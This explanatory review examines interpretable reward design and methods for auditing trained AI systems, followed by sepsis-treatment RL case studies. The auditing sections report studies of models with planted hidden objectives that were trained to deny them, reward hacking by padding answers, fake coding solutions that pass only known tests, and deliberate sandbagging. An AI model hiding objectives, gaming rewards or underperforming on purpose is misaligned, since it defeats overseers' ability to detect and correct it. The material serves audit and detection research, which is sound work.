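Sapora and colleagues tested it on 20 tasks in a grid world, with eight expert demonstrations per task. A neural-network method called GAIL had 2,000. The table gives success rates for policies trained on each reward:

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors in order | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches a key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
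| Several tasks with one reward | 95% | 31% | 92% |

The readable form reduced performance more on a simulated humanoid robot, where GRACE's rewards led to average returns of 5,809 and 5,921 with two different language models, compared with 6,521 for GAIL. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason over the long lists of numbers that describe the robot.

Rewards written in Python have been called "inherently interpretable and verifiable". The printed reward for setting a timer on a phone supports "verifiable", since anyone can calculate what it gives. It compares the digits on the screen with the requested ones from left to right, so a request for five minutes is checked against 500. A timer set to 50 minutes shows 5000, matches all three digits and earns 0.9. A timer set to 4 minutes 59 seconds fails at the first digit and earns 0.2. This makes sense as guidance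 for typing, and only the exact time earns the full 100. But if a developer reused the code for an infusion pump, a tenfold overdose would earn more than a dose that was very slightly too low.

The first half of the claim is doubtful. GRACE's printed reward for a one-legged hopping robot labels its inputs only as features 0 to 10, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to know what it rewards. According to its comments, negative values of feature 0 earn a "bonus". But the code adds twice the negative value, which is a penalty, and a later line subtracts more. A value of −1 therefore contributes −2.5, while a value of +1 contributes −2.0, even though the comments describe positive values as the ones to discourage. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot still earned 95% to 97% of the return from the true reward, so measuring performance would not have exposed the error.

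Sapora and colleagues also acknowledge that code is poorly suited to images and sound. They suggest letting programs call image classifiers or include small neural networks. An auditor could then read how the program uses the label "cat", but would have to test the classifier to learn which images get that label.

### Reward machines and the order of events

In the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order in which the agent opened them. A picture of two open doors looks the same whichever door the agent opened first, so a reward that depends only on the current picture cannot enforce the order.

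A reward machine solves this by keeping track of the stage a task has reached. It consists of a finite list of stages, and for each stage, the events that lead to another stage and the reward for each move. If the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, the rules could be:

- Stage 1: if the red door opens, go to stage 2 with a reward of 0. If the blue door opens, the attempt fails.
- Stage 2: if the blue door opens, the task is complete and the reward is 1.

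The policy also receives the current stage as an input, so it needs no memory of which door it has opened. An auditor can trace every route through the diagram and confirm that none gives a reward for doing the steps in the wrong order. The same form would suit a hospital protocol that requires a blood test before a drug.

Diagrams stay readable only while the task is simple. If a patient needs ten checks in any order, a single machine that tracks which ones staff have done needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, stages. Even a correct diagram can produce the wrong reward if the events it depends on are misidentified. If a neural network recognises each of three required events correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all three right only 86% of the time.

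### Rubrics and the graders who apply them

Written criteria are easy to read, but they may not be the criteria that people used. To build ProbeRM's rubric, GPT-6.1-Sol wrote criteria for each of 70 human comparisons, and a smaller model used them to choose between the two answers without seeing the human choice. If the smaller model disagreed with the human, GPT-6.1-Sol revised the criteria, up to ten times. This produced 68 successful sets, which GPT-6.1-Sol condensed into 25 criteria.

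This success rate is weak evidence for the criteria, because random coin tosses in place of the smaller model's judgments would have a 99.9% chance of agreeing with the human at least once in ten attempts. The number of attempts each set needed would be more informative, as would a test of the criteria on new comparisons.

Graders can also apply the same criteria differently. Two language models scored ProbeRM's training answers, and the team averaged their scores. A 2 and a 4 give the same average as two 3s, so the averages alone would hide serious disagreement. Even a grader that judges each of 25 criteria correctly 95% of the time, independently, would judge all 25 correctly for only 28% of answers. A developer could measure consistency by grading the same answers repeatedly and with different models, and report the results for each criterion.

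Having a language model grade every answer against a rubric is slow, and repeating the grading makes it slower. ProbeRM uses the rubric only in training and scored four benchmarks in 23 minutes with its smaller model and 33 minutes with its larger one. AutoRubric, which has a language model apply criteria to every answer, took roughly 6.6 and 11.5 hours, or about 18 and 21 times as long.

### Written reasons that did not produce the score

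Some reward models write an assessment of an answer before they score it, but a fluent assessment doesn't guarantee an accurate score. On the 1,000 human preferences in the ProbeRM experiments, the best such model of similar size matched the human preference 54.4% of the time, slightly less often than the best conventional reward model and not far above chance.

The stated reasons may also have had little to do with the score. Rudin's objection to separate explanations applies here, even though the same model produces the score and the explanation. An assessment might correctly note that an answer omits a drug interaction when the low score actually results from the answer's short length. The comments in GRACE's hopping reward and in the 2026 eBay program show how easily language models write descriptions that contradict what they describe. A reader can check those comments against the code,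 but a reward model's written assessment has no code to check it against.

The order in which a model writes its reasons and its score matters, because reasons written after the score cannot have produced it. Reasons written first may have influenced the score, and an auditor with access to the model can test whether they did. Suppose the assessment reads "omits the interaction with warfarin" and the score is 2 out of 5. The auditor changes the sentence to "explains the interaction with warfarin", leaves the answer being graded as it is, and has the model produce the score again. If many such edits leave the score unchanged, the stated reasons probably have little influence on it. If the score rises, the text does affect it, but the auditor still has to check whether the model based its criticism on the answer or on something else.

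## Inferring the objective of a trained system

An auditor may receive a finished system with no reward function, or with a description of the reward that nobody has checked. Such a description can be wrong even if its writers are honest. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) traced how a language model had learned to play Connect Four in earlier experiments. According to the project's own summary, training pushed the model away from moves that led to poor results, but the logs showed that the model had learned to copy those moves too, with less weight. One batch of poor results had a weight of 0.25, although the stated formula required a negative number.

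Asking the system about its objective is also unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 audit questions to a Llama 3.3 language model with no planted objective. The model falsely confessed on four of them, for example by agreeing that it had a hidden objective. The auditor therefore has to infer the objective from the system's behavior.

### Fitting a reward to what training changed

The usual method for inferring a language model's objective compares the finished model with the version that existed before reward training. The auditor gives both the same prompts, fits a reward function that scores the finished model's answers higher, and then tests this function on new prompts.

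The mathematics behind this assumes that training maximised the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. If π₀ is the old model, π the finished one and β the strength of the penalty, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

If β is 1, an answer whose probability rose from 10% to 30% gets a reward of log 3, or 1.10, and one that fell from 20% to 5% gets −1.39. An answer whose probability did not change gets 0, so the reconstructed reward describes only what the training changed. If the model gives the same bad advice in 5% of cases before and after the training, the reward for that advice is 0, and an auditor who took the reward for a full account of the model's tendencies would miss the problem.

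The old version may also be unavailable. A company may not release it, and a payment system trained from scratch never had one.

### An early test on small models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia language models to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the real reward. The models have 70 and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers then tried to recover the reward with a maximum-margin method, which pushes the scores of non-toxic and toxic texts apart. If x is the score of a non-toxic text minus the score of a toxic one, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, which adds an extra penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round.

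The reconstructed rewards classified 500 test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, reportedly slightly better than the real reward. This improvement would be welcome in a toxicity filter, but in an audit it is a kind of error, because a faithful reconstruction would repeat the classifier's mistakes, which are what an auditor most needs to find.

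The second check was to train the original models again on the reconstructed reward and measure how often they produced toxic text:

| Model | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the real reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on a good reconstruction | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Trained on a poor reconstruction | 16.5% | 23.6% |

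The result for the smaller model is fairly convincing. For the larger model, the real reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 percentage points, so a reconstructed reward that did almost nothing would also have produced a similar result.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. For the smaller model, eight of these functions classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some penalized toxic text heavily, while others mainly gave non-toxic text high rewards. The team sees this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the function that suits the task. It is less helpful to an auditor, who wants to know which function produced the existing model.

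### Keeping a probability for every candidate

Several members of the same team responded to this problem with a method that keeps all the candidates and records how probable each one is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, give each text a list of features φ from a frozen language model and assume that the reward is a weighted sum, θ·φ. The method begins with a broad bell curve over the possible weights θ and updates it by Bayes' rule:

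p(θ | pairs) ∝ p(pairs | θ) p(θ)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each pair.

Suppose there are only two candidate objectives, "be polite" and "be brief", and they start out equally probable. In one pair, the finished model's answer is politer but longer than the old model's. If the first candidate gives a probability of 0.73 to the finished model's answer being preferred and the second gives 0.27, the odds become 2.7 to 1 in favour of politeness. After three such pairs they are about 20 to 1. But if the finished model's answers are always both politer and shorter, both candidates may predict every pair equally well, and the odds will remain 1 to 1 even after a million pairs.

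The experiments used seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The real reward was again a toxicity classifier, and each model added about 20 tokens to each prompt from a public collection. The reconstructed reward scored the finished model's text higher in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. When the real reward was a model that scores helpfulness, the figure was 73% for both.

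Bou and colleagues fed in the pairs in five rounds and measured how far the distribution narrowed using the log-determinant, the sum of the log variances of all the weights. For the 1-billion-parameter model, it was −196 after single-round fitting and −897 after five rounds. The paper calls this difference dramatic, but it is spread over many weights. If there are 2,048 of them, the size of this model's internal state, the typical range of a weight shrank by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the pairs arrive together or in rounds, so the narrowing must come from additional pairs or from the method's approximation.

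The retraining check is better evidence that the later rounds helped. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on the rewards from rounds two to five wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as with the real reward. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0% for single-round fitting and 75.2% for the five-round version, so it would have been a poor way to detect the problem.

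The team also tested whether uncertainty about the reward could reveal shortcuts. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the resulting texts. The toxicity score alone did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.70 with the average reconstructed reward and 0.86 to 0.88 with the variance of the reward across candidates.

This variance probably indicates unusual text rather than a shortcut. It depends on the text's features and on how uncertain each weight is, but not on the average weights, so it would be the same whether the reward favoured the keywords or penalised them. It also correlated at 0.989 with a standard measure of how far a text lies from the training data. An auditor can use it to find cases where the reconstruction is unreliable, but needs another test to learn whether the system exploits a keyword.

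### IR3 and its scorecard

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, use a neural network as the reward, which can capture patterns that a weighted sum would miss. For each prompt, the network sees one answer from the finished model and four from the old one, and learns to pick out the finished model's answer:

P(answer i) = e^R(i) / (e^R(0) + e^R(1) + … + e^R(4))

If it scores the right answer 2 and each of the other four 0, the right answer's probability is 7.39/11.39, or 65%, and training raises that probability. The method needs only the two models' answers, not their weights or training records.

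The team tested the method on Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, trained on five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards ordered 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. They also shared about 91% of the answers in their top tenth, which are the answers that training a policy favors. The lowest correlation was for ArmoRM, the reward model whose weights change with the prompt.

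For the retraining check, the team trained the old model on each reconstruction and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the finished model. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that the judge had no preference. The team also compared several methods by the real reward that the resulting policies earned:

| Policy | Average real reward |
|---|---|
| Old model | 2.15 |
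| Imitation of the finished model's answers | 3.78 |
| Training on the reconstructed reward | 4.41 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 4.52 |
| Finished model | 4.55 |

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on the pairs without building a separate reward model, came closest to the finished model's behaviour. A method can therefore reproduce behaviour almost perfectly without giving the auditor a reward to read. The retraining check shows that a reconstruction contains enough information to recreate the behaviour, but not that it relies on the same features as the real reward. The scorecard describes the reconstruction's features, which may differ from those of the real reward.

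To make the scorecard, a sparse autoencoder splits the reconstructed score into named contributions. The team then looks for features that contribute unusually much when the model is reward hacking:

H = (average contribution in hacked answers − average overall) / standard deviation

The method flags features that raise the score and have an H above 2. For example, if unnecessary caveats add 0.3 to the score of a typical answer, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but add 0.9 to the score of hacked answers, H is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.2 = 3. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which the team grouped into elaboration, restatement, caveats and padding. Their combined contribution to the score detected hacked answers with an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for answer length alone.

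The best support for the scorecard comes from repairing a model. When the team subtracted the flagged features from an overcautious model's reward and retrained the model, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at about 90%. The flagged features were therefore related to the overcaution, even if their names are imprecise.

The auditor must supply roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking before the method can find these patterns, so the paper's claim that it does so "without being told what to look for" is only partly true. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method when nobody has anticipated the fault. A bank could use the method if it already suspected its model of padding its answers, but without that suspicion it would have no examples to start from.

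### Searching for an objective that someone hid

In a blind audit, one team trains a fault into a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. In the best-known case, a 2025 audit by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. People can audit the same model blind only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent that can repeat the search many times.

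The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. These range from harmless-looking habits, such as flattery, to more serious behaviours, such as writing reward functions with loopholes that let a system collect reward without doing its task. The developers trained each model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then trained it not to admit to the behaviour. The investigating agent, which runs on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and submits ten guesses, succeeding if any of them is right.

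| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Reading the results of another automated audit | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

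These rates overstate the agent's performance, since a human auditor who reported ten possible objectives, nine of them wrong, would have left the question largely unresolved. They also do not show the large differences between models. For models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Having a model write the user's messages worked well when the behaviour depended on who was asking. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When it had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

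Tools that read internal activity helped less than prompting tools. The agent recognised one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without sparse autoencoders, 8 with them, and 15 with each of two prompting tools. In another case, the autoencoder's features pointed to programming problems, but the agent failed to work out that the model was writing fake solutions that passed only the known tests. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that a tool can reveal good evidence without helping the investigator, though they expect more capable agents to narrow this gap.

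Two later studies report better results with access to a model's internals. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives, including the promotion of an invented dessert brand, in models from two families. The method removes the part of a model's activity that a set of reference models can explain and looks for features in the rest. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the ranking compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, so the search relied heavily on knowing in advance which prompts would do so.

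*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether AuditBench models show their planted behaviour. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven of 13 passed, and the fine-tuning method worked on all seven. If an audit tool finds nothing in one of the other six, the tool may therefore not be flawed.

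### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Level | What the auditor gets | A test it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | Reconstructing a reward from answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as word probabilities | Searching for failures with the help of those probabilities |
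| White-box | Weights, internal activity, gradients and the right to fine-tune | Probes, sparse autoencoders, further training |
| De facto white-box | The same analyses, run indirectly without copying the weights | The same |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and internal test results | Comparing the stated reward with the training logs |

Critics of relying on queries argue mainly that a system has far too many possible inputs to test. An auditor can find failures by querying but can't show that there are none, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' political views. Queries that find no pandering show only that the chatbot didn't pander in the cases tested. If a classifier can't recover the user's politics from the model's internal activity,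 that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander, although a more flexible classifier might still succeed.

Auditors can learn things from documents and data that they can't learn from the finished model. They may find that the people who rated answers were unrepresentative, or that the developer released the model despite knowing about a fault. The mistake in the Connect Four project was discovered because Luan and colleagues had the training logs.

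Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, and a stolen model could also help criminals. Casper and colleagues propose three protections. A company can let auditors run their analyses through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers. It can have them work in a secure room on its premises, as nuclear inspectors do. It can also bind them by confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that these measures could reduce the risk to roughly the level that a company already accepts from its own employees, who sometimes leave to join competitors.

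The interface is the least settled of these proposals. An auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers, so someone has to decide which requests are safe. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a request and having a third party rule on it. They also expect developers to restrict access unless the law requires them to provide more.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Queries show how the actual system behaves, work for any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The best tools in AuditBench needed no internal information, which seems to support this view, but they did require control over the raw text the model receives or the first words of its answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. The benchmark also didn't test fine-tuning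 or access to training data, two of the main benefits that Casper and colleagues claim for deeper access. A contract that promises an auditor "query access" should therefore specify which kinds of query it covers.

More access to a model doesn't guarantee that auditors will judge it correctly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one model correctly at first, and two once they could also train the models.

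### Many explanations and planted faults

Many different rewards could explain the same behaviour, so a reconstructed reward that predicts behaviour well on similar prompts isn't necessarily the correct one. In the example with polite and brief answers, the auditor could help distinguish the two explanations by choosing prompts for which a polite answer has to be long, such as a request to explain a refused loan. If the finished model writes longer answers than the old one on these prompts, politeness becomes the better explanation. None of the three reconstruction studies used prompts chosen this way, although Bou and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to guide data collection in future work.

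All three studies could compare their reconstruction with the real reward because the researchers had chosen that reward themselves. An auditor with an unfamiliar system can compare only behaviour, and the retrained models that wrote "Edit. And" show why someone should read the outputs as well as count the toxic ones. The studies also tested language models, mostly for toxicity, helpfulness and safety. A hospital's treatment system makes a series of decisions whose effects build up over days, and the single-answer model behind the Alignment Auditor does not account for such effects.

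Planting faults in a model lets researchers measure how often audits find them, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planted faults can also be harder to find if developers train the model to hide them. A success rate from AuditBench is therefore useful for comparing tools, but regulators can't use it to determine how likely an audit is to find a fault that nobody planted.

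## Sepsis treatment: rewards and patient states in a medical system

Researchers have trained many reinforcement learning systems on the same intensive-care records to recommend treatment for sepsis. In some studies, they varied only the reward or only the patient description and recorded how the recommendations changed.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection makes its own organs fail. Blood pressure can drop dangerously, and doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluids until they stop helping and then starting vasopressors, but doctors still debate the right balance. Excess fluid can damage organs, and vasopressors can harm the heart.

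### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the best-known system, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They trained it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, recorded in the public database MIMIC-III. They divided up to 72 hours of each admission into four-hour periods and extracted 48 variables for each period, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and drugs received. A clustering algorithm sorted these snapshots into 750 groups of similar cases. The policy receives only the group and chooses among 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor.

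The reward is given only at the end of the record, and is 100 if the patient was still alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor γ is 0.99. This reward is easy to understand, and few people would object to it. The 750 groups have no names, but the team checked that they partly reflect patients' diagnoses.

The team tested the system on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, using survival to discharge instead of 90-day survival as the outcome. The estimated return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The system recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the doctors' 17%. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations. But doctors and the system can easily agree about a patient who needs no vasopressor, and such a patient is likely to survive anyway.

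The scale of the reward allows a rough check of these figures. A survivor with a full record of 18 steps earns 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. If every record were that long, the doctors' 56.9 would correspond to a death rate of 16%, close to the actual 16.4%, and the AI Clinician's 84.5 would mean that nobody died. With shorter records, the AI Clinician's death rate could be higher, but no more than about 8%. Cutting deaths by half or more by changing the doses of two existing treatments would be extraordinary, since according to the paper every attempt to develop a new sepsis treatment in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed.

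### Estimating results from other doctors' decisions

Nobody treated a patient with the AI Clinician to obtain the 84.5. It comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates what a policy would achieve from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The version that the team used, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles the policy's recommendations:

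estimated return = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

ρᵢ = the product, over all steps, of π(a|s) / π_D(a|s)

Gᵢ is the return of patient i, π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would choose the dose the patient received, and π_D(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would.

A few patients can dominate this average. For the evaluation, the team assumed that the AI Clinician picks its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly, a patient whose doctor departed from the recommendation once gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a similar patient whose doctor never did. The doctors' fluid doses were close to the recommended ones about 36% of the time, and their vasopressor doses 58% of the time. If these matches were independent across drugs and steps, only about four in 10,000 patients with five-step records would have both doses match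 at every step. Real matches probably occur over consecutive steps, mostly in patients who need little treatment.

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how an obviously bad policy, one that never treats critical patients, can get a high estimated return. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are mildly ill, receive no drugs and survive, while the other 20 are critically ill and receive drugs, and 10 of them die. The doctors' average return, without discounting, is 80. The estimate for the never-treat policy gives the 20 critical patients weights near zero because their doctors did treat them. Their deaths therefore barely affect the average, and the estimated return is close to 100.

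Other estimators have different weaknesses. The direct method trains a model to predict the return of each action. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) warns that this method depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Doubly robust estimators combine the direct method with importance sampling. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimators but treats agreement between them only as a diagnostic, because they all rely on the same recorded patient states.

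### A patient state that hides severity

If the patient state leaves out something that influenced the doctors, the policy and its evaluation can go wrong in the same direction. Suppose a clustering algorithm puts 1,000 patients into one group, although half of them are much sicker than the rest:

| Patients | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| 500 moderately ill | 450 patients, 10% die | 50 patients, 10% die |
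| 500 severely ill | 50 patients, 60% die | 450 patients, 40% die |
| Whole group | 500 patients, 15% die | 500 patients, 37% die |

The high dose saves one in five severely ill patients and harms nobody. But the policy is based only on the bottom row, so it recommends the low dose for everyone. The evaluation also treats all patients as one group when it estimates how often doctors chose each dose. Doctors chose each dose half the time, so every low-dose patient gets the same weight, and the estimated death rate is 15%. The actual death rate under the doctors was 26%, so the policy appears to save 11 more patients in every 100. If a hospital followed the policy, 35% of patients would die. An evaluation that separated the two kinds of patient would give severely ill patients on the low dose nine times the weight of moderately ill ones, and would estimate a death rate of 35%.

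Komorowski and colleagues measured how much the evaluation depended on the way patients were grouped. They kept one policy fixed and estimated the doctors' behaviour from 500 different clusterings of the same patients. The AI Clinician's 95% interval was entirely above the doctors' in 66.4% of cases, but regrouping the patients removed this clear advantage in the rest.

Small groups of patients cause a different problem. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises a critique from 2019, the year Jeter and colleagues published *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to the critique, doctors' usual treatments have consistently low returns for the sickest patients, whereas a rare treatment can have a high return by luck. The AI Clinician ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, but five is still a small number.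 If 40% of patients in a group survive whatever the dose, there is a 9% chance that at least four of five patients on a given rare dose survive. With ten such doses, there is a 60% chance that at least one looks this good, and training would select that dose.

### Changing one choice at a time

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tested a later kind of system, in which a neural network encodes the patient's history as a list of numbers. Their baseline used one-hour steps, an encoder called an LSTM, a record of earlier treatment, and a reward for improvements in the patient's prognosis. They changed one choice at a time, using data from 7,956 patients, and compared the recommended doses:

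| Change | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|
| No record of earlier treatment | 1.6 to 1.8 times as much vasopressor, 1.7 to 3.1 times as much fluid |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| A GRU encoder instead of an LSTM | Fluids significantly more often |
| A reward for long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum 40% of the time |
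| A different random seed | Different vasopressor doses with similar estimated returns |

Only the first result has a clear medical explanation. Patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do badly, and their doctors hold back from giving more. Without a record of earlier treatment, holding back seems to cause the bad outcomes. The three earlier deep-learning systems that Lu and colleagues examined all left out this record.

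The choice of encoder is more troubling because LSTMs and GRUs are similar networks that perform about equally well on other tasks, and there is no medical reason to prefer either. Changing to four-hour steps made the LSTM version give high vasopressor doses more often, whereas it made the GRU version give high fluid doses more often.

Both versions were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to the least ill patients, yet they rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum doses that doctors commonly used. One would expect this if the encoders partly obscured how ill patients were, as the group in the table does, but Lu and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation.

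*An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared seven encoders on data from 19,418 patients. Each encoder learned to predict the patient's next measurements, and the team then trained policies on its output with the same algorithm. The encoder with the lowest prediction error (0.465) led to a worse policy than a simple encoder that ignored the patient's history. The encoder with by far the best estimated policy results had the second-highest error (0.489), so a hospital choosing by prediction error would not have picked it.

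The team also checked whether the encodings reflected three standard severity scores. The average correlation was between −0.01 and 0.01, and Killian and colleagues conclude that the encodings fail to capture this information. That conclusion may be too strong, because if half the numbers in an encoding correlate with severity at 0.5 and half at −0.5, the average is zero even though severity is easy to read from them. A linear probe would be a better test. When the team forced the encodings to track the scores, the correlations rose to between 0.31 and 0.67, but the policies did not improve.

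### Rewards that count intermediate measurements

A reward that arrives only at the end of the record gives a system little guidance about each dose. Many researchers therefore add rewards for changes in SOFA, a score from 0 to 24 for organ failure, and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Luo and colleagues describe three designs from this literature, and *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a fourth:

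| Design | During treatment | Survival / death |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0 | 100 / −100 |
| SOFA and lactate | −0.125 per point that SOFA rises, −2 tanh(rise in lactate), −0.025 if SOFA is stuck above 0 | 15 / −15 |
| SOFA and lactate, 2022 version | −0.1 × SOFA, −1 per point that SOFA rises, −2 tanh(rise in lactate) | 25 / −25 |
| Early warning score | Minus the patient's score, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 / −1 |

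Tanh keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2. In the second design, a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 1.52, the same as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the SOFA range. In the 2022 version, the same lactate rise is equivalent to a 1.5-point rise in SOFA. The printed formula for that version subtracts the later lactate value from itself, which makes the term zero. This is probably a misprint, but only the code could confirm it.

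The total reward is higher when lactate jumps and then recovers slowly than when it stays level. A jump of 2 lowers the reward by 1.93, and each of two later falls of 1 adds 1.52, so lactate returns to its starting level with a net gain of 1.1 in reward. The term for changes in SOFA doesn't have this flaw because, without discounting, its penalties and rewards cancel when the score returns to its starting value, as in potential-based shaping.

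The early-warning design can give a higher total reward to a patient who dies than to one who survives. Without discounting, a patient who survives 18 steps with a scaled score of 0.3 at each step gets −5.4, while one who has a score of 0.9 for two steps and then dies gets −2.8. Whether a trained policy would exploit this depends on the data.

Luo and colleagues ran 17,550 evaluations with three of these rewards, nine measures of performance and 13 groups of patients. They compared trained policies with simple baselines that many studies omit, such as choosing doses at random, giving no drugs, and imitating doctors. Under some combinations of reward and evaluation method, the random policy beat the trained ones. A developer who reports only one combination can therefore make a policy look much better than it would under another.

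Changing the AI Clinician's own reward had a smaller effect. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous decisions, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. They subtracted 30 points from the reward for each one and retrained the system. Out of 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original system 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

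The penalty removed only about 6% of the original system's hazardous choices. If survival and death are still worth 100 and −100, a penalty of 30 offsets a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, so the system should still make a hazardous choice whenever it estimates a larger gain. For this reason, Zhao warns against expressing strict clinical limits only as negative rewards. The patient groups may also contribute to the problem. If a group includes both patients with very low blood pressure and patients with normal blood pressure, they all get the same recommendation.

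The estimated return fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues point out that the estimate depends on the reward, so a stricter reward should lower it. The doctors' 0 is harder to explain, because on a scale from −100 to 100 it would mean that half the patients died, while 90-day mortality in the original Boston data was 18.9%. The scale may have changed between the two papers, in which case their figures are not directly comparable.

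### Rewards from doctors' decisions and notes

Inverse reinforcement learning could avoid these arbitrary weights by inferring what doctors are trying to achieve. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses deep inverse reinforcement learning to combine factors linked to death with indicators from treatment guidelines.

Doctors' decisions are an unreliable guide to their goals. In the data that Festor and colleagues used, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 54% of the moments when blood pressure was very low. An algorithm that assumed the doctors were acting expertly might infer that they don't mind low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have less organ failure, so their doctors may have judged that they could tolerate the low pressure. The inferred reward can't capture that judgement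 unless the patient state does.

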